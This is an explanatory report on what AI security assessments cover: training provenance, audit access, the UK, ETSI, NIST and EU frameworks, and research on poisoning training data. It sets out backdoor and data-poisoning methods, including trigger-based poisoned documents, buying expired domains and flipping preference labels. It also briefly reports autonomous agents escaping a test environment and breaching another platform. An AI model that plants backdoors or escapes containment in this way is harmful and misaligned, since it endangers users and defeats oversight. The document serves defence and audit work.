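# Which lifecycle stages an AI security assessment must cover, and whether a model's training can be verified

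## What does a security assessment examine, and what is training provenance?

A security assessment of an artificial intelligence (AI) system systematically examines whether someone can attack the system, tamper with it or make it leak information, and whether its safeguards work. A model's training provenance is the history of the data, earlier models, code and procedure that produced its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Provenance matters to a security assessment because some weaknesses enter a system during development, and an assessor who tests only the finished product may not find them.

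An assessment can include both evaluation and verification. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use "evaluation" for measuring or characterising a system and "verification" for confirming whether a specific claim is true. For example, trying to trick a chatbot into revealing a password is evaluation, while checking a developer's statement that it trained the chatbot only on licensed text is verification. Most questions about provenance call for verification, because someone wants grounds for believing a statement about how a model was trained.

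### The model and the system around it

A model is the trained component of a system, which is the product that people use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, since ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, content filters and web access. Many systems also have a system prompt (standing instructions from the operator), a retrieval store (documents that the software searches and passes to the model) and tools that let the model act, such as by sending a payment.

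The difference matters when something goes wrong. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a financial advice firm's third-party assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The cause could be poisoned fine-tuning data (harmful examples that somebody planted), a corrupted entry in the retrieval store, a malicious instruction in text that the assistant read, an update to the model, or a weak permission check on the transaction tool. Only the poisoned data and perhaps the update belong to the model's training history, but a client would see the same bad advice in every case.

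Suppose a hospital buys an assistant to draft discharge letters and answer staff questions. The vendor downloaded a model with public weights rather than training one from scratch. It fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a smaller, specialised set of examples) and runs the result on its own servers. The hospital can query the model through an API, an interface that lets its software send text and get replies. It also receives a fact sheet that names the base model and describes the fine-tuning data. This is a common position for a buyer. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* that a company or research institution that outsources fine-tuning can often reach the finished model only through an API and cannot observe the training.

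### From data collection to retirement

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) acknowledges that international frameworks divide a model's life into stages differently, but the order of events is much the same for most large models.

Developers and data workers first gather text, images and other material, much of it from the internet, then filter out harmful content, remove duplicates and put the rest into a standard format. Collecting data on this scale often strips away each item's context, which, according to *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), makes it hard to work out later who authorised its use.

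The next stage is pretraining, in which developers expose the model to billions or trillions of examples while a training program adjusts its weights. The *International AI Safety Report* states that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model with broad knowledge but little refinement.

Developers then refine the model. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on chosen examples, such as a large set of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, they reward good outputs and penalise bad ones, based on human preferences or, for mathematics and code, automatic correctness checks. They usually alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Several organisations may each do a round of refinement, and the hospital's assistant has had at least one round from a company that had no part in its pretraining.

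Packaging, which means writing the weights into files that other people can load, gets less attention. It often follows quantization, which rounds the weights so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) reports a census of 198 such model files. Up to three quarters had public full-precision weights to start from, but none met a protocol that required a record of the conversion software's release and environment. The researchers rebuilt three files exactly by guessing the environment. A more familiar danger is that some file formats can execute code when loaded, so a malicious download can do harm before the model produces any output.

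At deployment, the operator connects the model to its filters, prompts, documents and tools and opens it to users. Later updates repeat some of the earlier stages, because the operator may fine-tune the model again or connect a new database without repeating the pretraining. Providers sometimes make these updates without announcing them, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun list among the reasons why an outside investigator may be unable to reproduce an earlier result. Finally, the operator retires the model or transfers it to someone else. Training data, weights and configuration details remain after the service ends, and somebody has to dispose of them securely.

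### What the hospital would want to know

The hospital's questions touch nearly all of these stages:

- Is the model behind the API the same one that the vendor's security testers examined?
- Did the vendor really build it from the downloadable model named on the fact sheet?
- Did the fine-tuning include the hospital's own discharge protocols, as the vendor promised?
- Did the vendor keep other customers' patient letters out of it?
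- Did anything go in that the fact sheet omits?
- Did the vendor follow the training recipe it describes, including the safety training?
- What do the system prompt and retrieval store contain, and what can the tools do?
- Will the vendor announce changes, and will later versions descend from the same base model?
- What happens to the hospital's data and the fine-tuned model when the contract ends?

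The fact sheet may answer several of these questions, but the reader has only the vendor's word that the answers are true. Developers call such a document a model card. A comparison in *TAIBOM* (2025) classes model cards as descriptive only, without signatures, versioning or integrity checks. The answers can also be wrong without the vendor lying. Ogawa and colleagues mention omitted entries, incorrect entries and models that a third party has re-uploaded under another name.

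### Four levels of access

How many of the questions an assessor can answer depends first on what the assessor can reach.

With query access only, the assessor sends inputs to the running model and observes the outputs, without seeing the weights, training data or training records. This is called runtime-only evaluation, and it is the only kind the hospital can do by itself. Some APIs also return the probability that the model assigned to each fragment of text, which Ogawa and colleagues call "gray-box" access, though the tester is still working from outputs. Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors should have at least query access, because the evidence comes directly from the system under test, the same test works however the developer trained the model, and the developer need not open its code or data. They concede that query access cannot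 reveal whether the developer followed good practice. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) are more sceptical. They argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that there are far too many possible inputs to cover, and that queries are unreliable for finding failures that ordinary test sets miss, including backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when an input contains a secret trigger.

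An assessor who has a model's weights can examine its intermediate calculations, compare the weights with those of another model, and train a copy further to bring out dormant abilities. Anyone can do this with a downloadable model. The hospital could therefore study the public base model in this way, but that would not show it what the vendor had changed.

Training records are another separate category. They consist of the data, the code, the settings, the logs, the intermediate copies of the weights (checkpoints) and the developer's own test results. Casper and colleagues call access to such material "outside-the-box". They use "white-box" for access to the model's internals, while Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it for access to the internals plus the training data and the pipeline. An auditor who reports only "white-box access" therefore leaves it unclear whether they looked at the data,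 which can matter a good deal. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an auditing game in which a team with weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective and a team with only an API did not.

The fourth level is presence inside the developer during training. Brundage and colleagues expect that neither a few weeks of API testing nor a months-long audit with internal documents and staff interviews would detect undisclosed training runs. They think auditors could catch major undisclosed runs only under multiyear oversight, with continuous monitoring and an accounting of computing power. In January 2026 they judged that arrangement not yet feasible.

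On-site access does not guarantee a thorough assessment. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, the only external investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers had seven pre-agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) finds that even for routine work, outside evaluators often still get days rather than weeks.

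More access also helps with some questions more than others. In experiments on small classifiers, Goyal and colleagues found that extra queries and computing power helped more than inside access in estimating how differently a model treats two groups, but inside access was decisive in catching a developer who had reported the model's response to a different input. The value of access varies at least as much across questions about provenance.

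### Kinds of provenance claim and the evidence they need

A claim of *file integrity* is that one file is identical to another, for example that the vendor's server runs the same file its testers examined. The usual way to check this is with a hash, a short string that a public formula computes from a file of any size. Changing a single character of the file gives a completely different hash, so anyone who holds the file can recompute the hash and compare it with a published one. A digital signature also identifies the signer, who uses a secret key to produce a code for that file or hash, which anyone with the matching public key can check. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose using both to attach a developer's statements about training to one exact weights file. This establishes who made the statements and which file they concern, but the statements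 can still be false, and a model with a backdoor still has a valid hash.

The hospital cannot do even this much, because it never holds the file. Aguirre and Millet (2024) warn in *Verifiable Training of AI Models* that a malicious provider could have one model audited and then serve another, and users would have no way to tell.

Claims about data come in three forms that are easy to confuse. Let D be the data actually used in training and L the list the vendor declared.

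- *Inclusion* of an item x means x ∈ D. The vendor did use the hospital's discharge protocols.
- *Exclusion* means x ∉ D. The vendor did not use a certain letter from another hospital.
- *Completeness* means D ⊆ L. The vendor used nothing that is missing from its list.

Inclusion is the easiest to support from outside, because models tend to fit the examples they trained on better than similar examples they did not train on. Any test for this difference makes mistakes. Its false positive rate is the share of unused items that it flags as used. At a rate of 1%, a test of 10,000 letters that were not in the training data will flag about 100 of them. A stricter threshold lowers that number but misses more items that were used, a trade-off that Cen and Alur put at the centre of audit design. A correct positive shows only that the item was in the training set. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*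 distinguishes this from showing that anyone authorised the item's use or that it influenced the model.

A negative test is weak evidence of exclusion, because the letter may have been used in training and left a trace too faint to detect. Better evidence would cover all of D. If someone could establish completeness, that would settle exclusion too, because any item absent from L would then be absent from D.

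But a tester checking for completeness does not know what to look for. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) gave the verifier the declared data, the training code and the checkpoints, which is far more than the hospital has. Their test for traces of the declared data still could not detect secret additions, because a verifier cannot test examples they have never been shown. To catch additions, the verifier had to rerun parts of the training and compare the resulting weights, and even then could miss a modest amount of extra data confined to a few parts.

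*Lineage* claims concern a model's ancestry, such as the vendor's claim that its assistant comes from the named base model. (Data managers use the word for the path that a piece of data has taken.) *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) defines a model as derived from another if it starts from that model's weights and then undergoes further training, quantization or merging. Sharing an architecture or code does not count. Hugging Face hosts about 2.9 million model repositories, and *modelDNA* (2026) cites a finding that more than 60% have no documented parentage. The field for it is optional, and nobody verifies it. Testing a lineage claim involves comparing the two models, so the tester needs the supposed parent as well as the child. Resemblance alone does not show which model came from the other. Lineage matters to the hospital's security because attacks tuned on a public base model work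 better on its descendants than attacks tuned on unrelated models.

The remaining element is *procedure*, which covers the code, the settings, the amount of computation and the random seed, the starting number from which a training program generates its random choices, such as the order of the examples. The vendor might claim that it ran a published script for three passes over the data and did the safety training last. Different procedures can produce models that behave much alike, so good answers from the assistant are weak evidence of which one the vendor used. Tan and colleagues propose that developers log the scripts, library versions, learning rate, batch size, seed, chip type and start and end times, and bind that log to the finished weights. Repeating the whole run and comparing hashes is unreliable. Aguirre and Millet note that identical code and data can yield different weights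 on each run, so an honest vendor could fail the check.

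## Which stages do current standards require an assessment to cover?

The main standards on AI security cover every stage from data collection to retirement, mostly by placing duties on the organisations that build and run a system. They specify little about what a security assessor must examine. The fullest examples, the UK government's Code of Practice and the European Standard developed from it, are voluntary. The EU's AI Act is binding, but only for some models and systems, and it covers data and training in much more detail than disposal.

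### From the 2023 guidelines to a European Standard

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) led the work on the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, published in November 2023 with the endorsement of 19 international partners. The guidelines have separate parts for secure design, secure development, secure deployment, and secure operation and maintenance, but not for retirement.

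The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) then drafted a code with 12 principles and asked for comments between May and August 2024. DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) reports 123 responses, with support for individual principles ranging from 83% to 90%. After the consultation, DSIT added a thirteenth principle on end of life, which covers transferring training data or a model to someone else and taking a system out of service. It also widened the definition of a developer to include anyone who adapts an existing model, which includes the hospital's vendor.

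The finished Code came out in January 2025, and the government took it to ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, to turn it into an international standard. ETSI published a technical specification, TS 104 223, that April. ETSI (2025) counted 72 separately trackable items under the specification's 13 principles. National standards bodies from more than 30 European countries then gathered comments on the text during a three-month approval procedure. The resulting standard, EN 304 223, is ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which ETSI (2026) announced on 14 January 2026.

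The change from "TS" to "EN" meant that national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt EN 304 223 as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting ones. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) lists wider adoption, stronger credibility and alignment with European law as the benefits of the new status. Companies still do not have to follow the standard, but a buyer can write it into a contract, which is probably the most direct way for the hospital to make it binding.

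### Five phases, and where training fits

The Code and EN 304 223 arrange the same 13 principles in five phases:

- *Secure design* (principles 1 to 4) covers staff awareness, designing for security, analysing threats, and human responsibility.
- *Secure development* (5 to 9) covers tracking assets, securing infrastructure, the supply chain, documentation, and testing.
- *Secure deployment* (10) covers communication with users.
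- *Secure maintenance* (11 and 12) covers updates and monitoring.
- *Secure end of life* (13) covers the disposal of data and models.

Data collection and training fall under secure development rather than having their own phases, and the rules for them are spread across several principles. Principle 5 requires organisations to check and clean the data they use, and to do so again when they revise a model in response to user feedback. Principle 6 requires developers to keep non-public training data inside separate development environments. Principle 8 contains the rules on recording where data came from.

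The phases also do not exactly match other accounts of the lifecycle. A note in EN 304 223 maps them to ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI concepts and terminology. Secure design and secure development both map to the ISO stage "design and development". Secure deployment maps to "deployment", secure maintenance to "operation and monitoring", and secure end of life to "retirement".

That accounts for four ISO stages, but ISO/IEC 22989 has others, including verification and validation, continuous validation, and re-evaluation. EN 304 223 covers these checks in individual provisions on testing and monitoring. A claim that an assessment covers "the whole lifecycle" is therefore ambiguous unless the report lists the activities the assessor looked at.

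### What developers shall do and what they should do

In both documents "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. Since both are voluntary, a "shall" binds only an organisation that wants to claim it follows them. These are the provisions that bear most directly on a model's history:

| Subject | UK Code | EN 304 223 | Who has to act | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit trail for models, datasets and prompts | 2.3 | 5.1.2-3 | Developers | shall |
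| Re-running evaluations on released models they intend to use | 7.3 | 5.2.3-3 | Developers and system operators | shall |
| Hashes for model components supplied to others | 8.1.2 | 5.2.4-1.2 | Developers | shall |
| Origin and use of public training data | 8.2 | 5.2.4-2 | Developers | shall |
| Security testing before release | 9.1 | 5.2.5-1 | Developers | shall |
| New testing after a major update | 11.2 | 5.4.1-2 | Developers | should |
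| Secure disposal when ownership changes | 13.1 | 5.5.1-1 | Developers and system operators | shall |
| Secure deletion at decommissioning | 13.2 | 5.5.1-2 | Developers and system operators | shall |

The operative wording is the same in both documents. In January 2026 the trade association techUK reported in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* that the government would soon update the Code to match EN 304 223. The update should change these provisions very little.

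Someone who reads only the "shall" column might think that the hospital is well protected. The details are less reassuring.

The vendor must keep an audit trail of how it manages its models, datasets and prompts over their lifecycle, but nothing in 2.3 gives the organisations that deploy its systems a right to see it. Provision 8.1, which covers documentation of the system's design and maintenance, states only that developers *should* make that documentation available to those organisations. The vendor could therefore meet both requirements without showing the hospital the audit trail or the documentation.

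The rule on hashes has a similar gap because it applies only to model components that a developer makes available to others. The vendor can check the base model it downloaded if that model's developer published a hash, but the hospital has no file to check.

Provision 8.2, the most specific rule about training data, requires developers to document how they obtained data from public sources, where it came from and how they used it. But the hospital is mainly worried about private data, namely other customers' patient letters. The audit trail should include the datasets that contain these letters, and provision 8.1.1 recommends that developers document the sources of fine-tuning data. Neither the Code nor EN 304 223 requires developers to show that their list of sources is complete.

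Provision 7.3 is the one that requires the buyer to act. The hospital is a system operator, meaning an organisation that deploys an AI system within its own infrastructure, so it must re-run evaluations on the released model it intends to use. The vendor must do the same for the base model. This guards against relying on somebody else's test results, although the hospital's own evaluation is necessarily runtime-only.

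Provision 9.1 requires developers to test everything they release "as part of a security assessment process", but it does not define what that process must include. A developer could satisfy 9.1 by attacking the finished product through its API and handling data sources, hashes and disposal separately, in paperwork that the testers never see. Using independent testers (9.2.1) and sharing the findings with system operators (9.3) are only recommendations.

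The requirements for updates are weaker than those for first releases. Developers are advised, but not required, to treat a major update as a new version of the model and test it again, and neither document defines "major". An assessor could argue that an updated model is also a released model, so the mandatory 9.1 applies to it. System operators must tell users about a planned model update beforehand (7.4), and threat analysis must address the risks of any new setting or configuration option (3.1.1).

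The provision on retirement requires an organisation that decommissions a model or system to involve the people responsible for the data and securely delete "applicable data and configuration details". It does not mention the weights, which is a gap because a fine-tuned model may have memorised parts of its training data. However, the principle's heading refers to model disposal, and 13.1 includes models when ownership passes to someone else, so a careful assessor would still ask about the weights.

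### How an assessor would check conformity

EN 304 223 sets out what organisations have to do and refers to a companion specification, TS 104 216, for guidance on how to evaluate a system against its provisions. In January 2026, techUK described TS 104 216 as still in development. Without a common method, two assessors could reach different conclusions from the same evidence. One might accept a written policy as proof that an audit trail exists, while the other might pick a training dataset at random and ask the developer to trace it from source to model.

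When to assess a system is a separate problem. ETSI (2026) argues that one-off audits are no longer enough for systems that change through updates and retraining. Its specification TS 104 008, launched in January 2026, sets out a method for automated, ongoing conformity assessment. It covers quality, safety and transparency as well as security, so it does not replace the companion to EN 304 223.

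### The United States: guidance for developers and unfinished overlays

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has spread the subject across several documents, all of them guidance.

SP 800-218A, from July 2024, is the most useful of these for training provenance. It extends NIST's general framework for secure software development to generative AI and other large general-purpose models. It recommends that developers analyse data for signs of poisoning and tampering before using it, and track the provenance of training, testing and fine-tuning data "when known". That qualifier is sensible given how people assemble web-scale datasets, but it also lets a developer follow the advice while knowing little about much of its data. The document covers the stages from sourcing data to evaluating a model and building it into other software, but not deployment or operation.

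The Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596), which NIST issued as a preliminary draft in December 2025, is broader. It applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a catalogue of security outcomes that many organisations already use, to three subjects: securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. Only the first is about the security of the model itself. The Profile follows the framework's functions (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) and has no lifecycle stages, so assessors must gather its requirements for training from several sections.

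The third piece of work is a set of overlays for SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to a particular technology. NIST began the project as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) and renamed it COSIS on 20 October 2026. The project's page is now titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. The new name follows an executive order of 29 September 2026 that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST did not change its earlier documents, so both names are still in use.

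NIST plans overlays for five uses: adapting and using generative models, using and fine-tuning predictive models, running a single AI agent, running several agents together, and developing AI. The first would fit the hospital and the last would fit its vendor. On the project page, NIST has published a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive models from January 2026. It writes there that the project "will develop" the series, so it is too early to say how the overlays will treat each stage. They may eventually have more influence than the other NIST documents, because US federal agencies already have to apply controls from SP 800-53 to their own systems.

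In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK published *AI Data Security*, guidance on three kinds of risk: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift, a gradual change in the data a system receives compared with the data it trained on. The agencies recommend that organisations track where data came from, keep a signed record of changes that nobody can alter undetected, use digital signatures to authenticate revisions, and securely erase storage drives before reusing or discarding them. The guidance is more specific than the UK Code about how to protect a record from later editing, but it is no more binding, and it covers other parts of a system only where they involve data.

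### The EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation 2024/1689, is the only framework here that creates legal duties by itself. The number of duties depends on the category of system or model.

High-risk systems face the most requirements. According to the British Standards Institution (BSI, 2026), an AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and EU law requires a third party to assess that product. BSI gives the example of AI in medical devices. The Act also lists specific high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. Whether the hospital's assistant is high-risk would depend largely on its intended purpose. A tool that tidies the wording of discharge letters may not be a medical device, while one that recommends treatment probably is.

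For a high-risk system, Article 10 requires data governance that covers how the provider collected its data and where the data originated. Article 11 requires technical documentation before the system goes on the market, including, where relevant, the provenance of the training data, how the provider selected and cleaned it, and the training methods. Article 15 requires the system to maintain an appropriate level of cybersecurity throughout its lifecycle, including, where appropriate, measures against data poisoning and against tampering with pretrained components. The measures against tampering matter for any company that, like the hospital's vendor, builds on somebody else's model.

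The Act's duties continue after release. Article 72 requires post-market monitoring, in which providers collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is roughly a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Unlike "major update" in the UK Code, the term has a legal definition, and the new assessment it triggers is mandatory.

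The Act also gives outside assessors more access than the voluntary standards do. The outside assessor (a "notified body" in EU law) can get full access to the training data where necessary for its task, and to the model and its parameters if other means of checking have proved insufficient. According to BSI, a conformity assessment for AI in regulated products includes verifying models and datasets and reviewing the technical documentation. For most of the uses that the Act lists directly, however, the provider carries out the assessment itself.

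Providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, have a separate and shorter set of duties, which began to apply on 2 August 2025. They must document how the model was trained and tested, keep that documentation up to date, give certain information to companies that build on the model, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The European Commission can fine any of these providers from 2 August 2026, but those with models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring those models into compliance.

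The dates for high-risk systems are less stable. The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, in an amending package called the Digital Omnibus. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, wrote its guide to conformity assessment before the package was approved and planned to revise the guide afterwards. Providers should check the amended Regulation before relying on either set of dates.

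Technical standards are meant to turn the Act's general wording into specific checks. A provider that follows a standard the EU has formally recognised for this purpose is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. A draft security standard, prEN 18282, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), was available by July 2026. EN 304 223 is less closely tied to the Act. ETSI describes it as positioned to support the Act's security provisions, but says the standards that will underpin the law come from a different committee, run by the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Conforming to EN 304 223 therefore does not show that a vendor complies with the Act.

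### The frameworks compared by stage

In the table below, "binding" means the framework creates a legal duty for the systems or models it covers, starting from the relevant date. "Voluntary" includes provisions that use "shall" in a voluntary document. "Silent" means the framework has no specific rule for that stage.

| Framework | Data collection | Training | Deployment | Updates | Retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
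| UK government Code | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary; re-testing only a "should" | Voluntary |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary; re-testing only a "should" | Voluntary |
| NIST SP 800-218A | Voluntary | Voluntary | Silent | Voluntary, for fixing vulnerabilities | Silent on disposal |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile (draft) | Voluntary, in general terms | Voluntary, in general terms | Voluntary, in general terms | Voluntary, in general terms | Voluntary, in general terms |
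| NIST COSIS overlays | Voluntary, unfinished | Voluntary, unfinished | Voluntary, unfinished | Not yet settled | Not yet settled |
| *AI Data Security* | Voluntary | Voluntary, for data | Voluntary, for data | Voluntary, for data | Voluntary, for data |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding | Binding | Binding | Binding | Silent on disposal |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Binding, as documentation | Binding, as documentation | Binding, mainly as information for companies that build on the model | Binding, as updated documentation | Silent on disposal |

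Coverage is weakest in the retirement column. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep their technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, but this rule does not cover what happens to old weights or training data. Data protection law may apply to those if they contain personal information.

### Do these rules produce anything more than paperwork?

Under the voluntary frameworks, a developer writes its own records, decides how much detail to include, and need not let an independent person check them, so a dishonest or careless developer can produce a false or vague audit trail. Some respondents to DSIT's consultation opposed its plan because they wanted mandatory requirements immediately. Of those who answered the question about detail, 45% thought the draft Code was detailed enough to improve security, 32% did not, and the rest did not know. DSIT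 decided against adding sub-provisions, partly because it did not want the Code to be prescriptive, and commissioned a separate implementation guide. Respondents also warned that the market might not have enough people with the skills to implement the Code.

The best reply is in Provision 8.2 of the Code, which gives a reason for documenting public training data: developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. Suppose a security researcher reports that an attacker controlled a medical website for two weeks and filled it with harmful dosage advice. If a developer recorded the address of each page it collected, and when, it can check whether it took anything from that site during those two weeks. Without those records, it cannot rely on revisiting the site, which the owner may have repaired, or on testing the finished model, which may not show the effect.

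This reply seems right about data collection, and it is a strong argument for keeping records even when nobody plans to inspect them.

However, the Code only recommends recording the page address and time of collection, which make the search possible (8.2.1). The requirement is to document the origin of public data, and a developer could meet it with a sentence naming a large web archive, which would be useless in the example above.

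Ensuring that records are honest is harder, since a record made early can still be false. It helps if software creates the record during the work and the developer cannot easily change it afterwards. ETSI's TS 104 033 is a specification for the computing platforms that host AI. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026), it includes logs protected against alteration and deletion, and verifiable records of a model's development and training history. However, such logs cannot record training done on another platform.

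The rules on retirement can also conflict with those on documentation. If the vendor securely deletes its training data when the contract ends, as provision 13.2 appears to require, it protects the patients whose letters were in that data but destroys the material an investigator would need to check the vendor's list of sources. Neither the Code nor EN 304 223 explains how to reconcile the two. A vendor could keep hashes of the deleted files with the audit trail. An investigator could use them to recognise a file that turned up elsewhere, but not to reconstruct a lost one. The hospital would need to settle this in the contract before the vendor deletes anything.

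## What can go wrong in data collection and training, and what should an assessor check?

A model's training data comes from websites that other people run, from contractors who write and label examples, and from other models. Its starting weights may come from another company. Anyone who can alter one of these inputs, or the code that combines them, can change what the model learns before there is a finished model to test. Researchers have tried most of these attacks, though nearly always on models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

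### Web pages that change after someone lists them

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses rather than copies of the files, so each developer downloads the images separately. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that the files may have changed since the dataset's maker looked at them. Domain names expire, and whoever buys an expired one can serve any file from the old address. The researchers checked ten datasets in 2022 and found that $1,000 would buy enough expired domains to control between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each. For LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images, $60 would have bought control of 0.01%, or 40,000 images.

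Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way, because developers usually train on periodic snapshots of it and the snapshot program visits articles in a predictable order. Volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, but a malicious edit made just before the program reaches an article stays in the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues suggested visiting articles in random order, or holding back recent edits until moderators have had time to review them.

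One recommended defense for image lists is to publish a hash of each file next to its address, and six of the ten datasets adopted this. A mismatch shows that the file has changed, but the change may be harmless, such as a website resizing the picture. The hash also doesn't help if the file was already malicious when it was listed.

An attacker can try to plant text in a language model's training data by posting comments on other people's web pages. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often this would succeed. They sampled pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They replaced real comments with planted ones in their own copies of those pages, then ran the copies through the tools that developers use to extract and filter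 text. Extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and the filters let through 5.5% of those. The overall chance that a page would carry a planted comment into the training data is therefore 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%, which is roughly one page in 750. They also ruled out online advertisements as a route, because the content of advertisements does not appear in the extracted text.

### How few documents an attacker needs

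*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of samples an attacker has to poison stays nearly constant as the training set grows. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to poison a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger training sets safer and a figure of one page in 750 reassuring. The study testing that assumption was a joint project of the AI developer Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government research body) and the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI).

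The researchers pretrained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or word fragments). They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The attack succeeded if the model produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. It failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. At the inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated, an attacker would have to comment on roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into a training set, which is feasible with automated posting.

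The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. As a share of the largest training set, that is

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%.

This makes random inspection nearly useless for finding such an attack. If every document in that set were about the same length, there would be 155 million of them, and one in 620,000 would be poisoned. A random sample of n documents would include at least one poisoned document with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is 250 ÷ 155,000,000. For a sample of 10,000, that is 1.6%. To have a 95% chance, an inspector would have to read about 1.9 million documents, which would take about 15 years of full-time work at one a minute. The inspector would also have to recognise the poisoned document.

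Software can scan the whole set. A filter that catches 90% of poisoned documents would leave 25 of the 250, probably too few to matter in this experiment, though an attacker who anticipates filtering can plant ten times as many. If the filter also flags 1% of clean documents, it will flag about 1.5 million, which a developer can discard but nobody can investigate in full. Filtering can therefore protect a model even when an assessor cannot tell from the results whether anyone attacked it.

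Sampling is much more useful for fine-tuning, where the datasets are smaller. If 250 examples in a set of 20,000 are bad, a random sample of 240 has a 95% chance of including at least one, and the hospital's vendor could read that many in an afternoon. The vendor should not rely on a large number of clean examples to offset the bad ones. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight model, the attack worked about as well with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

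### Outside labellers

The people who write a fine-tuning set are the best placed to poison it. Souly and colleagues note that developers often gather this data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. They add that researchers know less about how practical this is than about how practical it is to poison web data.

A contractor would need to control only a small part of the training data. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a fine-tuning set of 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 teach the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of those refusals (2%) made the model comply with over 90% of harmful requests that contained a trigger, and with almost none that did not.

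Attackers can also target the labels used to train a model on human preferences. Labellers choose the better of two answers, and developers use those choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. The same researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers wherever a trigger appeared in the prompt. The swap doesn't change the wording of the answers, so a filter that looks only for harmful text would miss it. An assessor would have to compare the labels with fresh judgements of the same answers, and include enough prompts with unusual shared features to have a chance of including the trigger.

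### Text that another model wrote

Sampling assumes that a careful reader can recognise a bad example. That assumption fails for some data that models generate.

Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported an effect they called subliminal learning, and Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated and extended the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on the remaining lists. The student names cats far more often than before when asked for its favourite animal, although no training example mentions an animal.

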